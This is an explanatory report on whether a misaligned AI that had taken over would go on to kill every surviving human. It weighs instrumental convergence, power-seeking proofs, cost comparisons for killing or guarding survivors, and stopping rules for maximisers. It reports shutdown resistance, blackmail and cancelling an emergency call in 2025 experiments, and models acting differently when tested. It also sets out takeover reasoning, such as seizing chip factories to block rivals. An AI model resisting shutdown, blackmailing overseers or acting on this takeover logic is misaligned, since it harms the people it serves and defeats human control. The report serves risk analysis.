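# Would an AI catastrophe that killed or disempowered many people go on to kill everyone?

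## What the question is and what has to be explained

Some AI researchers think that a future AI system could kill a large share of humanity or take control of the world from humans. They worry mainly about misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals conflict with what its developers intended. Many of them have in mind a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. A reason to expect such a disaster is not by itself a reason to expect human extinction, though public discussion tends to treat the two as one event. The question here is whether an AI that had killed or disempowered many people but left survivors (a partial catastrophe) would go on to kill everyone.

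This is a question about a conditional probability:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe)

Most writing on AI risk concerns the first factor, whether developers will build such systems and whether they could control them. This report concerns the second, whether a catastrophe would go on to kill everyone. Keeping the two apart matters because people can agree on the chance of extinction for different reasons. Suppose two forecasters both put it at 5%. One thinks a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and would certainly kill everyone. The other thinks it has a 20% chance of happening and, if it does, a 25% chance of killing everyone. They have very different expectations of what an AI would do after it won.

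The equation is a little too simple because it leaves out outcomes that arrive without the catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add a term for these. In their analysis, the term mostly matters for a gradual loss of control in which no disaster ever happens. For extinction alone, it would cover a single blow that killed everyone at once. They also point out that the multiplication works even if the two factors depend on each other. The factors probably do, since a more capable AI is both more likely to win and better able to kill the survivors. The conditional chance is therefore an average over very different catastrophes.

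### Where the killing might start from

The first case is an AI that holds all the power while billions of people are still alive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, other than through deals with humans that the AIs largely keep. People are then disempowered, which means they have lost meaningful influence over their future. The AI has little to fear from them, so it would need some other reason to kill them. Greenblatt's main candidate is industrial expansion, in which AI-run industry grows very fast and could make the Earth uninhabitable as a by-product. He also thinks that protecting people from this would take so few resources that a very weak wish to keep them alive could be enough. The answer then depends mostly on what the AI values.

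If the AI has already killed most people and the rest are fighting back, killing more of them helps the AI protect itself, and Greenblatt doubts that a very weak wish to spare people would prevent many of these deaths. He expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of humanity, because they would find it harder to ensure victory any other way. The remaining question is why the AI would keep killing after the survivors stopped being dangerous, if they ever did.

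An AI might also kill many people and lose. A commenter on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which argues that AI would kill everyone, said that the first AI that tries to eradicate humanity may lack the capacity. Once people have shut it down, it can't hunt for survivors, and the question is then closer to the one people ask about nuclear war, whether the survivors can feed themselves and rebuild. The two cases still differ somewhat, because a pathogen that the AI released would keep spreading after the AI was gone, and because other AIs could try again. Greenblatt thinks that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them would gain from mass death.

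Another comment under Soares's post shows how much the starting point matters. Its writer guessed that a misaligned AI that took over had a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-in-three chance of killing the rest. That makes extinction about 33% likely when measured from the takeover and 67% likely when measured from the mass killing, for one person with one set of beliefs. (The commenter later lowered the figures.)

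### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Sienicki and Sienicki separate three permanent outcomes. Extinction, in their strict biological sense, means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, although people may still be alive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. This could happen without a disaster, and while people remain numerous and prosperous.

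They also define a combined event, which happens if any of these outcomes does. Its probability is useful to someone worried about humanity's whole future, but the present question requires the narrower probability that nobody is left alive. A permanent AI takeover counts as the combined event by definition, so after one the combined probability is 100% whether eight billion people live on or none do.

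Sienicki and Sienicki argue that global disruption does not imply civilisational collapse, and that collapse does not imply extinction. They think extinction needs a separate argument because people are hard to eliminate completely. Populations live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and some of their ways of adapting would outlast present institutions. A process that killed billions and wrecked every government and power grid would still need some further mechanism to kill the survivors.

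They give no probability, and nobody could derive one from this reasoning, which only establishes who has the burden of proof. The reasoning is strongest when applied to hazards that don't target people, such as a famine or a blackout, because living far from a city protects people less from something that searches for them.

It is not always clear what counts as killing everyone. Suppose an AI let everyone live out a normal lifespan but let no one have children. The commenter with the two-in-three estimate explicitly did not count that as killing. Greenblatt would count it as extinction, because he asks whether every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and as a result of it. Sienicki and Sienicki would say that a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct.

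Copies of minds also make it harder to say who has died. In the Redwood Research notes, a person counts as alive if an AI scans their brain and runs it as software with their consent, but as dead if an AI rewires them into somebody else without consent. Readers who think an uploaded person has died and been replaced by a simulation will get a higher death toll from the same forecast. In this report, extinction means the death of every human being unless a forecaster defines it otherwise.

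### Goals, means and intelligence

Most arguments about what an AI would do to survivors begin with the difference between final and instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. A person who wants to see the Pacific may also want money and a passport, but only for the trip. Killing people could be either kind of goal for an AI. It might want people dead as an end in itself, or it might want something unrelated to people and kill them because they are in the way. Most of the literature focuses on the second possibility. Sienicki and Sienicki call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question because a system can do enormous harm without hostility.

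Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival, resources and power. An AI that wants to prove theorems and an AI that wants to make steel would both do better with more energy, and neither could continue its work if someone switched it off. Researchers have proved versions of the claim for idealised agents, but for real systems it remains conditional. Sienicki and Sienicki say that whether resources or continued operation become valuable to a system depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI need not seek power at all. An AI that did seek power would have a reason to disarm people, but it would need a further reason to kill everyone.

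The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. It is a reply to the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself that killing people is wrong. Such a machine might know exactly what people think about killing and still not care. But the thesis is only about which minds are possible, and a mind that cares slightly about people is as possible as one that doesn't care at all. It doesn't settle which goals a system trained on human writing will end up with.

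Soares uses both ideas in his argument. He says that an AI wholly indifferent to people would kill them because it could use the energy in living things and in the sun, and because people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten it. He explicitly states that this isn't enough to show that everyone will probably die. That conclusion also requires the premise that the AI will not care about people at all, which he believes but doesn't defend at length in the post.

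### What people mean by "doom"

AI insiders often give a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the largest scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from September 2026, reports that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The article lists the 10–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome" given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, alongside other people's estimates of doom, so the numbers may not measure the same event.

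Academic writing can also be unclear about which outcome it means. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* uses "disempowerment" to mean mainly perpetual oppression or extinction, according to its author's online reply to a critic. The author agreed that the notion could have been clearer and that the ethical differences between those outcomes are important. One reader of the 2023 discussion had assumed that extinction made up more than 90% of the outcomes from unaligned AI. After finding that many participants disagreed, this reader no longer knew what "P(doom)" referred to.

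Commenters on Soares's post disputed whether the blurring is a kind of dishonesty. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the chance of a takeover involving billions of deaths was more like 50% than 99%. Another commenter, who agreed with him, wrote that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up controlling the distant universe. The commenter said that telling people they will almost certainly die, if one believes this to be false, "would be deceptive rhetoric", and compared it to climate activists saying that missing an emissions target would soon kill everybody.

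Soares rejected the charge. He admitted that he had given the question limited thought, because he mainly cares about the long-run future of the physical universe. But every plausible future he saw for humanity involved something he would clearly call death. He accepted that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would live on, confined to the solar system with poor technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He also didn't feel obliged to add a caveat for every exotic rescue, such as aliens restoring the dead. The commenter replied that in that case they disagreed about the facts.

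The disagreement between Soares and Christiano seems to be mostly about what will happen. If Soares's forecast is correct, "everyone dies" is a fair warning, and if Christiano's is correct, it is misleading. But some of the disagreement is about words, because Soares counts a future in which the AI replaces people with an improved facsimile as one in which it killed them. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has kept to the blunt version in public. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he said yes, provided that people build it with anything like modern methods and understanding.

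Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction given an AI takeover at around 25%. In the Redwood Research notes, he says that moving from a 10% to a 90% chance of extinction after a takeover probably shouldn't change a reader's actions much, because the takeover would be a disaster anyway. This is hard to fault as advice on whether to prevent a takeover, but it is less satisfying for people who want to know whether they would survive one.

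### The forces on each side

Several things could push an AI onward from a partial catastrophe:

- survivors who might fight back or build a rival superintelligence
- demand for energy and materials, with industrial expansion ruining the human habitat along the way
- goals with no upper limit, as in a maximiser, an agent that always prefers more of what it values (a satisficer, by contrast, accepts any outcome above a set threshold)
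- war or a race between AIs, in which a few days' delay could cost one of them a great deal
- a wish to do something to people in particular that amounts to killing them

And several could stop it:

- slight care, a preference for human survival strong enough to give up a tiny fraction of all resources for it
- uses for living people, as workers or trading partners
- bargains with outside parties, including aliens, and acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by predicting one another's choices
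- the difficulty of finding and killing the last survivors

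## Instrumental convergence and the threat posed by survivors

An AI that had taken over might go on to kill the survivors because they could still harm it. This fear rests on instrumental convergence. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including self-protection, that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. Even if nobody had given it a fear of death, the robot would resist being switched off because being off would stop it from winning more games.

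Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis. Besides survival and resources, the means he lists as useful for many different goals include keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and improving one's technology. He discusses killing only at the end of the paper, where he writes that an AI that cared only about calculating digits of pi would often have reason "to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". A footnote adds that humans might be such threats. But he argues that the AI would turn on people only if it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity than by continuing to cooperate. Whether it would kill the survivors of a takeover therefore depends on what it would still gain from their deaths.

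### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of these informal arguments for idealised agents in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects the reward that a reward function assigns to each one. An optimal agent always takes the route with the highest total reward.

A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can go left and shut down permanently, or go right into a room and settle in whichever of two spots it prefers. These three final states are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, but an observer doesn't know which is worth which. There are six ways to assign the points. Shutdown is worth 3 in two of them, and in the other four a patient agent does better by going right. If the room had 99 spots and every final state had a different value, going right would be best in 99 cases out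 of 100. The example assumes only that shutdown is one state and staying on leads to many, not that the agent likes being alive.

The general result concerns two actions, where the futures available after the first include a copy of those available after the second, with only the states renamed. If the rewards of any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, then, under conditions stated in the paper, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second. The proof pairs each version that favours the second action with a different one that favours the first, obtained by swapping the rewards of the matching states.

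Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it as an average:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much it values later rewards compared with immediate ones. V* is the highest total reward it could collect from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer change it. E takes the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the answer finite. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, while an agent that can choose freely between two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws.

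The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the only outcome is a "game over" screen, while thousands of futures remain possible if the player stays alive. Most reward functions, including many very different from the game's real scoring, therefore give a patient agent a reason to avoid the ghosts.

Real AI systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) partly addresses this by extending the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing a parameter can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. A larger limitation is that neither result covers how power-seeking affects other people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand whether, when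 or why power-seeking disempowers others.

### What the critics dispute

Much of the philosophical criticism starts from the difference between having power and pursuing it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. He imagines a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and finds that it would be more likely than chance to make choices that leave less to luck, keep its desires as they are and give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival or gathering resources. An AI that only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no use for world domination, because pursuing it would delay the delivery.

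Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that Gallow mostly studies single decisions, while dangerous behaviour would involve a long series of them. They also argue that disempowering humanity would be very useful to an AI with open-ended goals, and that a sufficiently superior AI would find it easy, so the drawbacks would be small. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small has already assumed something about what the AI wants. This is a good objection to a proof that claims to assume nothing about the AI's goals. It is less damaging to a forecast, because most goals give some weight to time and risk, and a very capable AI would probably need less time and take less risk.

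In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks the leading arguments fail to show that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He also raises two objections to the theorem that are hard to dismiss.

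One argument imagines that the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep, for example, but can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the theorem's way of counting, most agents should go in. Either they would, which gives the designers an easy fix, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is just shutdown divided into more states, in which case counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour.

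The other objection is that counting possible goals does not give the probability that training produces them. Thorstad illustrates this with his own preference for helping an old lady across the street rather than robbing her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, but this doesn't mean he nearly became one. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point, since they note that designers usually try to specify good rewards. Training can still go wrong, but the theorem does not establish how often.

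Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends instrumental convergence. He defines power in four ways and shows that each is a convergent goal in at least a weak sense. He also proves that no complete ranking of an agent's options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. An agent that is happy with most outcomes wants the power to rule out the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to bring about its few favourites. The argument is much stronger for an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Most agents of the kind he models would want such power, unless they already expected to do very well without it or the attempt would require large sacrifices.

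Tarsney seems right that instrumental convergence makes a takeover tempting to an AI that could easily carry one out, but this leaves open what would happen to people afterwards. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three possible meanings of "disempowerment" and argues that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

### What experiments have found

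Researchers have also tested whether current AI models resist being shut down. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. In an early round, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even though it had been instructed to allow it. In later rounds with more models, the rate reached 97% in some conditions and varied a lot with the wording and position of the instruction.

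The models may have been trying to finish their work rather than to survive. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran a version of the test and told the models explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task. The models they tried no longer resisted. This is not entirely reassuring, because the chess robot in Omohundro's talk doesn't value survival for its own sake either. It resists being shut down because it could then no longer play chess.

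In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave sixteen models control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a room where he would die without help, and the model could cancel the emergency call. Most of the models canceled it in at least some runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they called the setup extremely contrived.

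These were 2025 models, and newer ones are harder to test. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. It also cites 2026 incident investigations as evidence that AI systems pursuing reward knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

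The experiments make it harder to dismiss instrumental convergence as a projection of human instincts onto machines. But they are weak evidence about survivors, because in every case a person or process was about to stop the model. No experiment tested how a model with secure control would treat people who could no longer stop it. Such a scenario would be hard to make convincing to a capable model.

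### From power over people to killing them

An AI can have complete power over people without killing them, much as most people who seize a country leave its population alive. It could take away their weapons, their computers and their control of industry. After that, it would have much less reason to kill them for the sake of power. Near-absolute power is tempting because the alternative is usually much worse, but an AI that already had it would gain very little from killing a farmer in Peru.

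The value of keeping options open may even give an AI a reason not to kill everyone. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Their results suggest that optimal agents would tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it permanently removes options. Killing everyone would also be irreversible, since the AI could never again study people, bargain with them or find a use for them. According to Thorstad, Gallow similarly argues that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. But unlike the vase, living people might close off some of the AI's options, and the case for killing them depends on how likely that is.

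The best-known reason to think survivors would threaten an AI is Soares's point that they might build a rival superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he adds that an AI that left people alive would have to watch all of them indefinitely while they tried to evade its surveillance. He thinks it would be much easier to take them apart for materials.

He doesn't put numbers on either option, but Christiano does in his reply. Christiano thinks that people would pose a negligible threat to a very powerful AI, and that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to guard against humanity and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience. Another commenter on the post suggested assigning several superintelligent AI police to every person, and argued that running them would take little energy compared with what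 people need to stay alive.

A rough calculation suggests that an AI that had already expanded into space could guard every survivor with a tiny share of the energy available to it. Suppose guarding each person takes 1,000 watts, about ten times what a human body uses. Guarding eight billion people would then take 8 trillion watts, which is roughly a fifty-trillionth of the Sun's output but about 40% of the power people use today. An AI that had just taken over and still depended on existing power stations couldn't spare that much power, so it would have to watch people much more crudely.

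An AI might not need to watch everyone, however, to stop people from building a rival superintelligence. Building one takes large data centres full of specialised chips, and very few factories can make the most advanced chips. An AI that seized or wrecked these data centres and factories would set potential rivals back by years without killing most people. Soares could reply that people might eventually find a way to build a superintelligence with less hardware, or might have hidden some hardware. That risk would matter a lot in the first few months, but much less once the AI was far more capable than anything people could build in secret.

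### When killing would be worth it

The disagreement is easier to see as a comparison of costs. Suppose the AI measures everything as a fraction of what it hopes to achieve in total. It will kill the survivors if

p + g > k + v

where p is the chance that they ruin its plans despite its guards, g is the cost of guarding them, k is the cost of killing them (including the risk that the attempt goes wrong) and v is any value it sees in keeping them. The figures below are only illustrations, although those for the strong AI follow the limits that Christiano gave.

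| | Weak AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that survivors ruin its plans (p) | 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion |
| Cost of guarding them (g) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| Cost of killing them (k) | 1 in 200 | 1 in a trillion |
| Value (v) needed to spare them | 6 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

The last row is p + g − k. The weak AI spares people only if they are worth at least 0.6% of everything it wants. For the strong AI, a billionth is enough, a threshold six million times lower.

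If v is zero, the strong AI kills everyone too, because the tiny risk people pose to it still outweighs the effort of killing them. Soares is therefore right about the AI his post describes, which is wholly indifferent to people and has no other reason to keep them alive. Christiano is right that with such small numbers, almost any preference about people would decide the outcome. They disagree about whether v would be zero, and this question matters more as the AI becomes more powerful, because the other terms shrink.

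The comparison also shows why a barely superhuman AI might be deadlier than a more capable one, as Greenblatt expects. Christiano thinks a weak AI might also threaten people to make them back down, then carry out its threats. Rendall and colleagues write that before an AI reaches superintelligence, people may fear that it will gain the upper hand and the AI may expect them to shut it down, so both could have an incentive to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate. After a secure takeover, people can no longer strike, so most of that incentive disappears.

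An AI's weakness can also protect people. If the weak AI had a one-in-five chance of exposing itself by attempting a massacre, k would be 0.2 and it would do better to wait. If it needed human workers to keep its power stations running, v might be larger than everything else in the comparison. The most dangerous AI in this respect would be able to kill people reliably and run its own machines, but not yet able to guard people reliably.

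An AI might not stay in this position for long, and the 1% risk in the table covers the whole time that it remains weak. If the AI expected to become far stronger within a month, it would only have to survive until then, and holding people back for a few weeks might be safer than trying to kill them all. But if people were about to switch on a rival, a month would be far too long to wait. Which option is safer depends largely on how quickly the AI can become secure after winning, which nobody knows.

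### How the threat falls as people die

The AI could stop after killing only some of the survivors, but the comparison so far treats them as one group that it either kills or spares. A better comparison would consider how much safer each further death would make the AI.

Killing 30% of the world's eight billion people would leave 5.6 billion. If the deaths were random, most governments, armies and chip factories would still have enough staff to function after an interruption, and the survivors would have strong reason to fight, so this may be the worst point for an AI to stop. Killing 99% would leave 80 million people, slightly fewer than live in Germany, scattered across the world without working supply chains.

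Survivors' ability to build a rival AI would probably fall much faster than the population. If 30% of people died at random, a team of ten specialists who can do the work only together would have about a 3% chance of surviving intact (0.7 to the tenth power). If 99% died, the chance would be one in a hundred billion billion. This example exaggerates the effect, since survivors from different teams could join up and train new people. But making advanced chips takes many thousands of specialists in several countries, and scattered survivors would also have to find food.

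An AI that was killing people for its own safety would gain much more from killing 99% of them than from killing 30%, and very little from killing the last 1%. Those survivors might rebuild an advanced industry after some generations, but the AI would have had the same time to grow. Some small groups would still be a threat. The crew of a submarine armed with nuclear missiles is more dangerous than a million subsistence farmers. That would give the AI a reason to hunt for those groups, but not to kill everyone who is left.

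There are at least two exceptions. An AI badly damaged in the fighting might have no lead over people who were rebuilding, and would then have reason to keep killing them. An AI might also use a weapon it couldn't stop, such as a contagious disease, and kill far more people than its safety required, even though it had nothing to gain from the last deaths.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings, one of which is a well-known story of an AI that kills everyone. The AI gains people's trust, takes over government and industry, and builds a robot economy that no longer needs human workers. In 2030, it then releases engineered diseases that kill almost everyone within hours, and drones kill the few survivors. By that point people pose no serious threat to the AI, which kills them because they are in the way of its expansion. This very pessimistic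 scenario is not evidence that an AI would behave like this, but it illustrates why an AI with nothing to fear from people might still kill them all.

### Several AIs and failed attempts

Soares's argument is simplest when there is one AI and people are the only possible source of a second. If several powerful AIs already exist, killing people doesn't remove the danger of a rival. It could still help in a fight between AIs, because people might be working for the other side, or because an AI that ignored people's safety could more quickly seize what they depend on. In his comment, Christiano calls conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doubts that AIs would fight over resources for long, because he thinks a single AI would gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano expects. Another commenter thought that even competing AIs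 would probably cooperate to disempower people and settle their own differences later.

Greenblatt thinks that more rogue AIs would make mass death more likely, and a rough example shows why. If each of fifty rogue AIs had an independent 2% chance of gaining from a pandemic and starting one, the probability that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The probability could be much lower if the AIs were copies with the same goals, because they would tend to make the same decision. But the AI most willing to kill could set the outcome for everybody, even if other AIs preferred to keep people alive.

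Some of these attempts would fail, and a failed attempt might kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave humans in control. The survivors would be much more suspicious of the next AI, which would make a second takeover harder but also give a later AI more reason to see them as dangerous. In the table's terms, their wariness raises both p and g. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that some measures could save many lives even if they didn't ultimately prevent a takeover.

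He also says an AI might hold back because it wants human allies during the transition and would find it harder to keep them if it were killing people. He groups together deaths from the takeover itself, killings that help the AI keep power, and deaths from failed attempts. Assuming that industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he guesses that this category would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Extinction accounts for 5 of those 25 percentage points, so on his guess four-fifths of the expected deaths would happen in scenarios where some people survive.

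## Where an optimising system stops

The AI in the *AI 2027* scenario kills people because they are in the way of its expansion, even though they no longer threaten it. An AI that already had as much as it wanted would not have this reason to kill. A maximiser never has as much as it wants. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would keep making paperclips until it ran out of matter and energy.

Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that giving an AI a finite goal may not make it stop. *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group on the book, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it still does better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by doing nothing, because it might have miscounted or its memory might be wrong.

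Suppose an AI has to make 1,000 paperclips and its only objective is to maximise the probability that it has succeeded, which is now 99.9%. A recount would raise this to 99.99%, a gain of 0.0009, and a second would raise it to 99.999%, a gain of 0.00009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the AI keeps counting if there is no penalty for a recount. If each recount instead subtracts 0.0005 from the AI's objective, the AI recounts once and stops, because the gain from a second recount would be smaller than the penalty.

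| Recount | Chance of success afterwards | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.99% | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| Second | 99.999% | 0.00009 | −0.00041 |
| Third | 99.9999% | 0.000009 | −0.000491 |

The AI recounts once and stops. It stops there entirely because of the drawbacks of recounting, which its developers may never have specified, and not because of the number 1,000 in its instructions. The drawbacks must also matter to the AI. If the recount used electricity that a hospital needed, that would affect the AI's decision only if it cared about the hospital or had to pay for the electricity.

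A very small penalty for each recount would still stop the AI fairly soon. If the penalty were a trillionth, the AI would recount nine times instead of once. But if each recount needed ten times as many computers as the one before, and the penalty stayed the same, the ninth would need a hundred million times as many as the first.

An AI might run out of useful checks. If it suspects a fault in its own memory, adding a thousand cameras that feed the same memory may give it no new information. But it could still spend resources on defence. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from the website of Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical superintelligence that only wants a particular car to be red. It could keep making sure that the car was red and build defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue.

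These arguments are sound for an agent that has only one goal and no reason to limit its effort. People don't spend their lives checking that they locked the door, because they have other things to do. Whether a real AI would stop therefore depends on what other goals it has and on what kind of AI people build.

### Why companies may not settle for an easygoing AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (originally a 2024 Twitter thread) that an AI with no interest in people would not give up even the little sunlight they need. He recognises that this assumes the AI wants all the energy it can get, and he gives several reasons to expect that it would.

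One reason is market selection. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a 1-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or some startup would continue. *Can we just make it lazy?*, also from the book's website, adds that users won't want an AI that is lazy about their requests. These arguments imply only that an easygoing superintelligence probably wouldn't be the last one anybody built, not that it is impossible or unstable.

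Yudkowsky also thinks that training AIs on harder problems makes them more tenacious by default, since it rewards them for noticing errors and trying again. He compares them to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn although it has no passion for chess. Someone could write a version that gave away a pawn or two when a win was certain, but that version would be no simpler to build.

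The market argument is convincing about effort during a task but weaker about what happens afterwards. A customer who asks an AI to fix one bug wants it to try hard, but not to rewrite the rest of the program or spend a week checking the fix. The companies that pay for the computers want the same. Commercial pressure should therefore produce AIs that are persistent but stop when the task is done, though it may not do so reliably.

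AIs that seize power would tend to be more ambitious than the average AI that companies build, because an AI that needs few resources has little reason to take over. This makes the market argument less important, since a few ambitious AIs could be enough for a takeover even if most AIs were unambitious. But an AI with a modest goal might also seize power, only because people were about to switch it off. Once it was secure, it might want very little more.

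### Whether a satisficer would stay one

A satisficer whose threshold is a 99% chance of at least 1,000 paperclips could meet it by making 1,000 paperclips and stopping. It could also meet it by building a maximiser that turns the planet into paperclips, and nothing in its rule favours the first plan over the second. Yudkowsky concludes that satisficing is unstable, because a satisficing AI might build a maximising successor or rewrite itself as a maximiser. This argument is about the structure of agents, so it would apply even without competition between companies.

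The argument is correct, but it shows only that the satisficer is allowed to build a maximiser. Whether it would do so depends on how it searches for plans. If it takes the first acceptable plan, it will probably find one for an ordinary paperclip machine before one for a new superintelligence. The satisficer would also have to build a mind that reliably shares its goals, which human developers haven't learned to do. It might well judge that a successor had less than a 99% chance of doing what it wanted.

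A maximiser, once built, would be hard to get rid of. A satisficer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of building one on any given day would have about a 31% chance of doing so within a year. A satisficer that runs for a long time therefore needs some further reason not to build a maximiser. A mild preference against building one might be enough, if it lasted.

*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the same website, predicts that such laziness wouldn't last. Developers could penalise an AI in training for doing too much, but according to the page this would produce only a "surface patch" that would not survive as the AI became more capable and modified itself. Its main reason is that planning to push the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than planning to push it a little and make sure that nothing else pushes harder. It calls this a recurring lesson of past research. The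 argument is a reason to distrust a lazy superintelligence, but it doesn't show that one would fail.

### One open-ended goal among many

Yudkowsky's remaining argument starts from a guess about training, which he expects to give an AI a messy collection of goals. If it has a hundred goals, he thinks there will probably be at least one that it can always serve a little better by using more energy.

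*Can the AI be satisfied* explains this with human examples. A scuba diver fights for air when the tank fails, but doesn't stockpile ever more oxygen at home. The same diver may also want to make the world better, and would keep doing so for a long time if it were easy. Because the desire to make the world better has no limit, the two desires together have no limit either.

The logic is right, but an AI can always want more of something without being willing to do anything to get it. A stamp collector may always want another stamp and still not rob a neighbour for one. A fully satisfied desire, like the diver's desire for air, no longer competes with the open-ended one, but a desire not to kill people is never permanently satisfied, because each new plan could involve killing them. An AI with a hundred goals is more likely than an AI with three to have an open-ended one, but it is also more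 likely to care slightly about people.

Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that many intelligent people don't want to rule the universe. He replies that nobody has ever offered it to them, so their apparent lack of ambition proves little. This is a fair point, and it also applies to today's AIs, whose modest behaviour may reflect a lack of opportunity, but it doesn't show that people or AIs would accept such an offer.

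### Proposed stopping rules

The quantiliser, designed by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, is one of several alternatives that researchers have suggested to plain satisficing. It starts from a range of plans that people consider fairly safe, such as those a human worker might come up with, and ranks them by how well they serve the goal. Then it picks one at random from, say, the top tenth, instead of taking the best. If one in a million of the original plans would be catastrophic, the chance of picking one of them is at most one in 100,000, even if they all rank in the top tenth.

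That limit applies to each choice separately, so an AI that made 100,000 choices might be expected to make one that is catastrophic. Choosing from the top millionth instead of the top tenth would make the AI more effective, but would remove the protection. The method also needs a range of normal plans to start from, which is hard to specify for an AI that had just taken over the world, because no human worker has been in that position.

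Another approach is to penalise side effects, meaning changes to the world that the task didn't require. This adds the penalty that was missing from the paperclip example. But designers have to decide what to compare the world with. If they compare it with the world as it was before the AI acted, the AI may try to stop people from changing anything. If they compare it with what would have happened had the AI done nothing, an AI that cured a dying patient might have a reason to kill the patient afterwards, because the patient would have died without the cure.

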